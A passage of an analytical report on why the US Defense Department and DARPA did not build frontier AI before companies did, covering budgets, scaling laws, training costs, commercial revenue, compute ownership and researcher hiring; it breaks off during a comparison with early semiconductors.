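Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026 through the ordinary budget. The total in the table also includes $467 million from a separate law passed in 2025.

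DARPA can build a demonstrator with its advanced technology money, but it has no money for the three stages that follow, which cover prototypes, full development and the improvement of systems in service. In the ordinary 2026 budget, those stages came to about $112 billion across the department, about 26 times DARPA's whole budget. A program manager whose experiment succeeds therefore has to persuade someone else, who usually already has other plans, to pay for the next step.

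### A budget planned years ahead

The department plans its spending five years ahead and starts work on each annual budget well over a year before the fiscal year begins. Congress then has to pass it. For fiscal 2025, Congress kept research funding at the 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The department can move money during the year, but under the Senate Appropriations Committee's guidance for fiscal 2026, it must ask Congress before shifting more than $15 million in research funds.

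A DARPA program manager who saw a surprising result would find it hard to spend ten times as much on it the next year, because that would require an approved plan, a budget line and a military service willing to give up something else.

Still, the budget cycle can move quickly when political leaders want it to. Funding for the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, rose from $135 million in fiscal 2025 to $1.876 billion in 2026. The Pentagon also requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, under a budget line that had received nothing in the previous two years, according to the military news site Defence Blog.

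Both sums depend on special legislation outside the regular budget, which is a poor basis for work that has to continue. The 2027 request for the Defense Innovation Unit fell back to $523 million. Even so, these cases make it difficult to blame the slow budget process alone, because it delays large programs that officials want but doesn't explain why they never asked for one.

DARPA has also received little of the Pentagon's new research money. The department requested 63 percent more for research in fiscal 2027 than it had in 2026, counting the special legislation in both years, but only 5 percent more for DARPA.

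### How much of the money goes to AI

DARPA spent $322.3 million on AI research in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $323.9 million in 2025, or about 7 percent of its budget. The figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual White House report to Congress. They cover only work mainly about AI and exclude, for example, robotics or cybersecurity programs that use AI as a tool.

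For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting the amount to $241.8 million. It proposed about four times as much, just over $1 billion, for DARPA's research on electronics for computing and networks.

DARPA is also no longer the main federal funder of AI research. It supplied about three-quarters of federal money for the field in 1984, but only about 14 percent of the comparable total in 2025, when the National Science Foundation spent considerably more. Officials have changed how they count this spending since 1984, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop.

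### The bet on a third wave

In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign to spend more than $2 billion over several years on new and existing programs (DARPA, 2018). At the time, it was running more than 20 programs to advance AI itself and over 60 others that applied AI to problems such as finding and repairing security flaws in software.

DARPA justified the campaign with a history of AI in three waves. In the first wave, people wrote rules by hand, as in the expert systems of the 1980s. In the second, which DARPA dated from the 1990s, programs learned statistical patterns from large datasets. DARPA thought this approach had deep limits because such systems needed a lot of good training data, did not adapt when conditions changed, came with few guarantees about their performance and could not explain their results. Steven Walker, the agency's director, said that training a machine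 for every eventuality was "not only costly, but ultimately impossible". In the third wave, systems would understand context and adapt to new situations.

The timing was unlucky, since OpenAI had published the first of its GPT language models three months earlier.

AI Next also included a fast track for new ideas. DARPA aimed to start these projects within three months of announcing an opportunity, and gave researchers 18 months to show that a concept was feasible. This schedule is quick by government standards, but it also favors many small trials over one long effort.

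The programs on explanation, robustness and common sense produced useful research. Teams in the Explainable AI program, which began in 2017, found ways to show which parts of an image most influenced a classifier, and tested whether such explanations helped its users. The robustness program produced public software for testing how easily doctored inputs fool a model. The third program, Machine Common Sense, tested AI systems on things infants know, such as that hidden objects still exist, and on written questions about everyday situations. None of the three produced a general-purpose system on the scale of a frontier model.

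DARPA's list of limits has held up only in part, but it was largely right about data, reliability and explanation. Frontier models still learn from enormous amounts of data, more than anyone used in 2018, although most of it needs no labels. Nobody can guarantee how the models will behave. They explain their answers fluently, but the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

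Walker's reasoning was wrong about adaptation. A user can describe a new task to a frontier model in ordinary language, and the model will often do it without further training. Michael testified that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used commercial models on a Pentagon platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished in six weeks. Such orders can exceed 2,000 pages and had previously taken six to nine months. Michael was promoting the platform and did not compare the quality of the results. But no developer had prepared a model for that exercise, although Walker's reasoning implied that someone would have to.

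DARPA described the weaknesses of machine learning fairly well but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Much of the common sense and reasoning it hoped to get from a third wave came instead from making second-wave systems far larger and training them further.

### Whether scaling was the wrong kind of problem

One explanation for this mistake is that DARPA's rules favor new ideas, while large models needed steady spending on a known one. Researchers found that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, a pattern described by scaling laws. After that, much of the progress came from using the same methods on a larger scale.

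In its 2026 call for proposals, DARPA seems to rule out large-scale building. It excludes research that mainly brings "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of the art" and seeks approaches outside the mainstream. DARPA has used similar wording for many years. It also requires a project's cost and scale to suit the office's resources. A proposal to train last year's network with ten times the computing power would offer little that was new and would have trouble meeting either requirement.

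Heilmeier's other questions are less of an obstacle. Scaling laws supply a numerical target, which most DARPA programs can't offer at the start. The main problem is the end date. When an ordinary program succeeds, its work is done and somebody else can take over, but when a larger model turns out better, the natural next step is to train an even larger one.

The novelty argument is also much stronger for 2026 than for 2018. In 2018, few researchers expected that enlarging a language model would produce general abilities, so a program to try it would have been unconventional enough for DARPA. The agency's leaders bet on a third wave instead, though no rule required it, because they judged from the evidence that machine learning would run into its limits. Many academic researchers made the same judgment.

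DARPA's commitment to a technology can outlast a single short program. In *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta describe "multigenerational programs", in which DARPA follows up promising results with more work. DARPA gave further funding to both speech recognition and neural networks in this way.

Have Blue is the best evidence that DARPA can also pay for a big demonstration of something the services do not want. But stealth had two advantages that a large language model would have lacked. A test flight could settle whether stealth worked, because radar would either detect the aircraft or not. And the Air Force already had a budget for buying combat aircraft and training pilots, so its leaders knew what to do next once they were convinced. No military service was similarly set up to adopt software that could write, translate and answer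 questions about almost anything.

Scaling was therefore awkward for DARPA, mostly because it had no obvious way to keep enlarging large language models after a successful first program. It could probably have paid for an early experiment with them if its leaders had believed in one.

### What DARPA's AI programs aim at in 2026

In May 2026 DARPA restored the name its main computing office had under Licklider, the Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026). The following month, the office called for proposals for AI that uses much less energy, so that it can run on equipment in the field, far from any data center. It also sought AI that soldiers can understand and trust, and ways to reduce the risk that machines act against human interests.

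For software in general, DARPA prefers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for producing a program along with evidence that it does what it should. Another program can check that evidence. These methods are a direct attempt to supply the guarantees that DARPA found missing in 2018.

*DARPA Solicitation for Decentralized AI Research (DICE Program)* (2026), a summary on the procurement site Govly, describes a program on systems of many AI agents that can grow, adapt and withstand failures without central control. In a separate robotics program, DARPA has tested self-driving vehicles alongside Army units.

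None of these published aims involves training a frontier model. This is consistent with federal policy, since the National Science and Technology Council describes government AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". The Army has applied the same reasoning to its own laboratories. Chris Manning, who oversees Army research, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) that the Army had reviewed its whole program to find areas where it should "rely more on commercial sector innovation". It now plans to build on heavy private investment in autonomy and communications, and to spend more of its research money on long-range weapons and defenses against drones.

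## The computing, money and people that large models required

The Army can base its plans on private investment in AI because companies took over the expensive part of the field in the 2010s. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They formed a small company, which Google bought in 2013. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. From then on, company employees took most of the main steps toward frontier models.

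### From image recognition to GPT

The 2012 result suggested that a known method could beat cleverer ones if it had enough data and a large enough network. According to Defense One's *Is 'Big AI' beating 'small AI'*, three critics of the industry's "bigger-is-better" approach trace that approach to the 2012 result.

For language, the next big step was the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, finishing each word before starting the next. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once, in an operation called attention, and learns which ones matter for interpreting each. The comparisons don't depend on one another, so many chips can share the work. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) tested the design on translation. The transformer translated English into German better than the best earlier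 systems and took much less time to train. Six of the eight authors listed Google as their employer, and the other two had also done the work there.

Google published the design, so competitors could use it. OpenAI began building its GPT models on it in 2018. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights (also called parameters). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens.

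The largest version could do tasks that OpenAI had not trained it for, after seeing a few examples or none. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, and that average accuracy across 42 tests rose steadily with model size. Specialized models still did better on some of the tests, but a larger version of a known design had started to show adaptability. Two years earlier, DARPA had expected that adaptability only from a third wave of AI.

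### The scaling law of 2020

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would predict text better. A few months before the GPT-3 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported how well a language model predicts text depending on its size, its training text and its training compute. All ten authors listed OpenAI as an employer, and Jared Kaplan also listed Johns Hopkins University. Four of them (Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) later helped found Anthropic.

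Researchers measured a model's quality by its loss. For each token in a test text, the computer takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next. The loss is the average of these numbers, so lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero.

When a developer chooses the best model size for its budget, the loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

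L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The exponent is tiny. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3 percent, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11 percent. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

A small fall in the loss can still be worth having. A loss of 2.5 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8 percent. With ten times the compute, the loss would drop to about 2.23 and the probability would rise to nearly 11 percent for every token the model writes.

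Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend held over more than six orders of magnitude, and that the design of the network hardly mattered by comparison. Varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. A developer could therefore build a better model with more chips, more text and a larger network, without needing a new idea.

This "law" is a curve fitted to experiments, and the researchers who fitted it expected it to flatten eventually because text is never fully predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, adds a constant for the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and treats the formula as a local model whose slope can vary between settings.

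### The revision of 2022

Two years later, researchers at Google's DeepMind found that developers had been using their compute inefficiently. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

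"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of the difference between its results and those of Kaplan's team to the schedule used in the earlier experiments. During training, a computer adjusts the weights by large amounts at first and by smaller ones later, and this works best if the schedule ends when the training text runs out. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all its models, so a model checked partway through looked worse than it would have with a shorter schedule. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than those in the later paper.

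To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. They gave it 70 billion weights instead of Gopher's 280 billion, but trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a common rule of thumb. By that rule, OpenAI would have done better to spend GPT-3's compute on a model of about 51 billion weights and a trillion tokens. Following the ratio also helped commercially, because a smaller model costs less each time a customer uses it.

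### Why a predictable return justified larger budgets

Scaling laws let a company forecast part of a large model's performance before paying to train it. Its researchers train a series of small models, plot their loss against compute on logarithmic scales, and extend the nearly straight line to the amount of compute they plan to use. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. As Hoffmann and colleagues point out, developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once, so a planning mistake is expensive.

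With such a forecast, managers could treat a very large run more like building a bigger factory than gambling on an invention. But the curve predicts only the loss, not whether the model would write usable software or whether anyone would pay for it. Companies and their investors took that risk, but they could take it in stages because they could sell each model and see how customers responded before committing to a larger one.

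Companies have also departed from simple scaling when its results disappointed them. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for its initial training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer. OpenAI broke the pattern in 2025, after its large model GPT-4.5 was received coolly. By then, developers were putting more effort into later stages of training. Overall spending still kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

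The critics in Defense One's 2024 article (Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker) argued that the gains from larger models shrink quickly compared with the resources they use. The scaling law shows the same diminishing returns. Whether the gains are worth it depends on the user, though. A company with millions of customers can spread the cost of a slightly better model over all of them, while a soldier with a poor radio link may need a small model that runs on a drone. The article warned that research on small models could suffer as the field concentrated on large ones. The criticism may help explain why the Pentagon felt little need of its own to pursue scale, but it was a poor forecast of what customers would buy.

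### What one training run costs

The cost of GPT-3 is easy to estimate. Using the rule of six operations per weight per token, its final training run took

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a run by dividing its total operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rental price. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, which can perform at most about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips ran at 25 percent of that speed and each cost $1.50 an hour, the run took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $4.2 million.

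Either assumption could easily be off by half, but another method gives a similar answer. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the chips lost $4 million in value while OpenAI used them to develop GPT-3, including for experiments.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that xAI needed 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. The cost rose much less than the compute because chips had improved. Training GPT-3 on H100s would have cost less than half a million dollars, at $2 an hour and 40 percent of the chips' top speed.

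The Grok 4 figure relies on vague public statements by xAI. It also implies that the chips ran at about 57 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is high. At 40 percent, the bill would have been around $700 million.

GPT-3 was cheap compared with DARPA's spending. An average DARPA program costs very roughly $13 million a year, so one program manager could have paid for GPT-3's training run with a third of a year's budget. Grok 4's final training run cost as much as seven to 12 average programs over their full duration. That was about a tenth of DARPA's budget for fiscal 2026, and one and a half times what the agency spent on AI research in 2025.

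Even this comparison is too favorable to DARPA, because the final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data and other research. Somebody had to pay for this work first, although a competitor that learned from OpenAI which ideas worked could then skip much of it.

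A developer or its cloud provider has to buy the chips before anyone can train on them. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million for hardware and energy, but the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The run cost much less because it used only a small part of the chips' working life, and OpenAI's cloud provider could use them for something else afterward.

| Item | Estimated cost | Compared with DARPA's fiscal 2026 budget |
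|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, final run (2020) | $4 million | 0.1% |
| Average DARPA program, one year | $13 million | 0.3% |
| GPT-4, final run (2023) | $40 million | 0.8% |
| Average DARPA program, whole life | $40–67 million | 0.8–1.4% |
| Grok 4, final run (2025) | $490 million | 10% |
| Purchase of the hardware that trained GPT-4 | $800 million | 17% |
| OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | $5 billion | 104% |
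| A one-gigawatt data center | $38 billion | about 8 times |

The data center figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The other estimates use different methods and are in dollars of different years, so small differences between the figures are not meaningful.

According to Cottier and colleagues, the cost of the final training run for a frontier model multiplied by about 2.4 each year between 2016 and the end of 2023. DARPA's budget grew by somewhat more than a third from 2020 to 2026. An ordinary DARPA program could have paid for an early experiment with a large language model, but within about five years the same line of research would have taken up the agency's entire budget.

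### How products paid for larger models

Companies could keep up with these costs because each model helped pay for the next. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes such a reinforcing cycle, and OpenAI went through it several times.

OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. The next year, Microsoft's GitHub used a related model in Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the technology familiar to the general public. OpenAI's products now have about a billion users.

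The users brought in revenue. Fast-growing companies often report a "run rate", which is a recent period's revenue projected over a year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. By October it was $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), which corrected earlier reports of about $70 billion.

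Rising revenue then attracted investors, who covered spending that sales could not yet pay for. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

Most of the money went into computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the power capacity of the computers OpenAI used as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

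In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers and the rest for research and training. The research and training produced each new model, which brought in more customers.

Competition pushes commercial developers to release models quickly. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that a developer earns back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay in releasing a finished model therefore leaves less time to recover its cost. A successful DARPA program, by contrast, earns no revenue to fund the next one.

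Anthropic has grown even faster than OpenAI. Its revenue run rate went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to a company filing described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The two companies' combined run rate is about 27 times DARPA's annual budget.

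The cycle can also slow down. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth might slow sharply. Yet it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports. Anthropic would need years of revenue growth to justify these commitments.

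Commercial money also affects what developers build. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, lists four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments and the developers' own internal use. With nuclear technology, the US government built the bomb first, and a 1954 law then opened the way for private power plants. In AI, by contrast, companies were at the frontier from early on, and the military was one possible customer among many.

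### Who pays for the data centers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Except for CoreWeave, a newer company, these suppliers were large and profitable before the AI boom, and several had spent years building data centers for other customers. They could make investments that a young company could not.

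Their spending in 2026 is enormous. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the latest guidance from four companies:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

This is nearly three times what the four spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Another count, covering five companies, puts the total at up to $828 billion, which *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links to a sharp fall in technology shares.

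Not all of this money buys AI chips. Amazon's total, for example, also includes warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest is used for tasks such as choosing advertisements, recommending videos and running other companies' models. These uses help explain why industry got ahead, because they gave the large technology companies a reason to buy AI chips whether or not frontier models paid off.

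The companies are also nearing the limit of what their own earnings can pay for. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow more or draw on savings.

### From government supercomputers to private ones

Governments once owned most of this kind of computing. In 2019 the largest computer suitable for AI was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Energy Department site. It had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million. According to data from Pilz and colleagues, companies held less than 40 percent of the world's AI supercomputing that year, while governments and universities held about 60 percent. By early 2025 companies had about 80 percent, and governments and universities about 15 percent. Jointly owned machines made up the rest.

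These shares come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so their real share was probably even smaller. Governments can also rent computing from companies, which ownership figures don't show.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that companies in China together had just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Epoch AI lists a significant minority of the total under "other" owners and has no separate category for governments.

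The US government had suitable hardware at the start. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the Energy Department's Frontier machine at Oak Ridge was still the most powerful AI supercomputer in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its rated speed was higher than that of any single system a company was known to have.

Theoretical speed, however, is a poor guide to how well a machine can train a large model. The Energy Department had also bought Summit and Frontier for many kinds of science, so climate researchers, physicists and others shared time on them. Training a language model would have required a large part of such a machine for months, and an even larger machine soon after. Companies bought hardware to train such models. By March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and more than 50 times the computing power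 of Summit.

### Researchers and their pay

Frontier models also depended on a fairly small group of specialists, and most of them went to companies. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 44 percent in 2010 to about 66 percent in 2019, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. Very few went into government. Industry accounts for an even larger share of notable new models.

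The teams grew along with the models. Cottier and colleagues counted 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, while Google listed 941 for its first Gemini models, many of whom played only a small part. Salaries and shares for research staff made up between 29 and 49 percent of the cost of developing the four models Cottier's team studied, so in some cases people cost nearly as much as computers.

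Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical researcher or engineer cost about $330,000 a year, with a likely range of $210,000 to $690,000. The main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 in 2026. The government could match the base salaries they assumed, which were only $140,000 to $160,000. But a government agency cannot offer company shares, which they valued at $35,000 to $490,000 a year and which account for most of the spread in total cost.

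These figures cover the years up to 2023, and competition for the best-known researchers has since become much fiercer. According to press reports in 2025, a few of Meta's offers exceeded $100 million. AI companies can afford high pay because they employ few people relative to their revenue. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that Anthropic was earning about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any technology company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public firms.

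Government pay limits matter less for DARPA than for military laboratories and for officials who have to judge what contractors tell them. DARPA has special authority to pay some experts more, and its research takes place at companies and universities, which set their own salaries. A defense contractor could in principle have hired the same researchers as OpenAI, but it would have had trouble offering them a stake in a company that might grow a hundredfold.

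Researchers went to commercial labs for the money, but also because they could use the most chips there and see millions of people use their work. Some did not want to work for the military at all.

### Citizenship and clearances

Many of these researchers could not easily have joined a secret defense program. About 64 percent of the new AI PhDs at North American universities in 2019 were international students, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, and most of those who graduated in the United States stayed there to work. Six of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper were born outside the United States.

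US rules treat such people differently depending on the work:

- Federal agencies can generally hire only citizens for civil service jobs.
- Only citizens can hold a security clearance. The government can give a noncitizen limited access to some secret information, but it does so rarely and only when it needs that person's particular skills.
- Export rules on military technology are looser, since they allow permanent residents and refugees to see controlled technical data. Someone on a student or work visa needs government permission.

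A researcher who arrives as a student may need many years to meet these requirements. An immigrant normally has to be a permanent resident for five years before applying for citizenship, and people born in India or China often wait years for permanent residence. Even after the researcher becomes a citizen, investigators consider relatives and property abroad, and a clearance can take many months. A company can hire the same person on a work visa within a few months of graduation.

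Whom a defense program could have hired would have depended on how secret it was. DARPA funds a good deal of open university research in which foreign students can take part, and its Deep Learning program included a group in Montreal. An open program to train a language model in 2018 could have hired nearly anyone, but a classified one would have had to recruit mostly from the minority of new PhDs who were U.S. citizens, while Google and OpenAI were making them offers.

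## Whether a defense program could have built frontier AI first

An open defense program could have hired nearly anyone in 2018, and an early language model would have fit within DARPA's budget. There are four main explanations for why the Department of Defense did not build one first: it lacked the money, its institutions could not spend money this way, its experts did not expect scaling to work, and consumer markets gave companies a lasting advantage. Several can be true at once, and they do not all apply to the same years.

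### Money

This explanation fails if the department was paying for much costlier projects while companies trained the early frontier models, and it was.

Nobody seems to have published the total cost of frontier training up to GPT-4, but figures from Cottier and colleagues allow an estimate. They put the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, at $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the development cost of the four models they studied most closely, so GPT-4 as a whole cost roughly $140 million to $190 million. Their list of frontier models has 41 entries from late 2015 to the end of 2023. If all 41 had cost as much as GPT-4, the most expensive of them to train, the total would still be under $8 billion. A more realistic estimate takes five models a year and divides the cost by 2.4 for each year further back:

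5 × $190 million × (1 + 1/2.4 + 1/2.4² + …) ≈ $1.6 billion

This leaves out research that did not lead to a large model. DeepMind alone cost Google more than $1 billion a year by 2021, so a full count would add several billion dollars.

The atomic bomb cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* converts this to about $36 billion in today's dollars. Estimates for Apollo differ more. The Congressional Research Service's figure is about $150 billion in today's dollars, adjusted for ordinary inflation, while The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion. Its estimate has a wider scope and uses a price index for aerospace projects, which has risen faster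 than consumer prices.

For a current weapon, the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that Sentinel, the Air Force's new nuclear missile, would cost $141 billion in 2020 dollars.

| Item | Approximate cost in today's dollars |
|---|---|
| Frontier model development, late 2015 to 2023 | $1.6 billion (at most $8 billion) |
| Manhattan Project | $36 billion |
| OpenAI's computing in 2026 | $50 billion |
| Sentinel missile | $175 billion |
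| Apollo program | $150–309 billion |
| Capital spending of four technology companies in 2026 | $720–740 billion |

The Air Force requested about $3.7 billion in research money for Sentinel in fiscal 2024 alone, enough to pay twice the realistic estimate of what frontier development up to GPT-4 cost.

By 2026, AI spending had grown beyond what the Pentagon could easily match. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's computing costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). The 2017 figure is little more than the yearly cost of two average DARPA programs. Worldwide capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*), about the size of the whole Pentagon budget. Lack of money therefore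 helps explain why the department could not easily catch up now, but it does not explain why the department never started.

### Institutions

The department had no routine way to build a frontier model, since DARPA's programs are temporary and no military service had asked for one. But it has built large new systems outside its routines before, and each case is evidence that it could have done so again.

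The Manhattan Project, the extreme case, cost 15 times its original estimate of about $148 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that congressional leaders gave the War Department "essentially a 'blank check'" while knowing almost nothing about the work. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan cites Corona, the early spy satellite program that dropped film canisters from space. Its backers kept funding it through about a dozen failures before it returned any pictures. More recently, the Defense Department quickly developed armored vehicles that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts.

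All of these projects had advantages that a language model lacked in 2018. The Congressional Research Service compared the bomb and the moon landing with federal energy research after the oil crisis of 1973. Both responded to a threat, had a single clear goal, and had the government as the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to appeal to private buyers. It cost $118 billion over 35 years (in 2008 dollars), more than Apollo, and most observers consider it less successful.

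Developing a general-purpose language model looked more like energy research than like developing the atomic bomb. The model had no agreed purpose, no rival was known to be building one for military use, and most of its eventual customers were private.

The National Security Agency is harder to fit into this account. It had a secret budget of more than $10 billion in 2013, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and it also had very large computers and many mathematicians. Because it intercepts foreign communications, it needed machine translation and could have used a good language model immediately. Nothing public suggests that it tried to train a frontier model, and its institutional position doesn't explain why not.

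The Pentagon was also preoccupied with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Erin Dumbacher, a former Pentagon adviser, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the wars and the technology they needed took "huge percentages of the defense budget". A president or a defense secretary could have changed those priorities, so the institutional explanation covers only what the department does by default. Its institutions could have built a model if someone at the top had wanted one badly enough.

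### Expectations about scaling

Few senior defense officials wanted to build a frontier model because few believed that a larger language model would be worth much. DARPA's public commitment to a "third wave" of AI supports this explanation. The explanation would be wrong if officials had believed in scaling early and still declined to act, or had rejected a proposal for a large model because of its cost, but no such case from before 2020 is known.

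Buchanan's account of his time in the White House is consistent with this. He became convinced of the importance of computing power between 2018 and 2020, and argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that American policy should focus on it instead of data. He told ChinaTalk that when he joined the White House in 2021, he still held hypotheses that he "believed were sound but couldn't prove to anyone".

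Once this small group of officials had the support of their superiors, they spent 2021 and 2022 preparing limits on the export of advanced chips to China rather than starting a government model. By then GPT-3 already existed, American companies were ahead, and protecting their lead was cheaper than competing with them. So disbelief explains the lack of a government model well until about 2020, but less well after that.

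Most companies did not expect scaling to work either, but private funding comes from many people who can each decide alone. An idea that most experts doubt therefore has a better chance with private funders, since it only has to convince one or a few of them. OpenAI needed a few donors and then Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. A DARPA program manager with the same idea would have needed a series of approvals.

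### Consumer markets and the case of semiconductors

OpenAI had built GPT-3 and finished the main training of GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so consumer sales did not pay for the early models. Consumers contributed indirectly, through the Google advertising income that paid for the research on transformers and the video games that paid for much of the development of Nvidia's chips. The stronger claim is that markets give companies a lasting advantage, so they would have overtaken a defense program even if the program had built frontier AI first. Semiconductors offer a way to test this claim because the military was their main early buyer.

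Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed the first integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon, in 1958 and 1959. The companies did the original work on their own initiative. The circuits were too expensive for nearly all civilian uses, but designers of missiles and spacecraft would pay for anything that saved weight. According to the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), defense and space took 100 percent of American production in 1962, 85 percent in 1964, 53 percent in 1966 and 37 percent in 1968. The average price of a circuit fell from about $50 to $2.33 over those six years.

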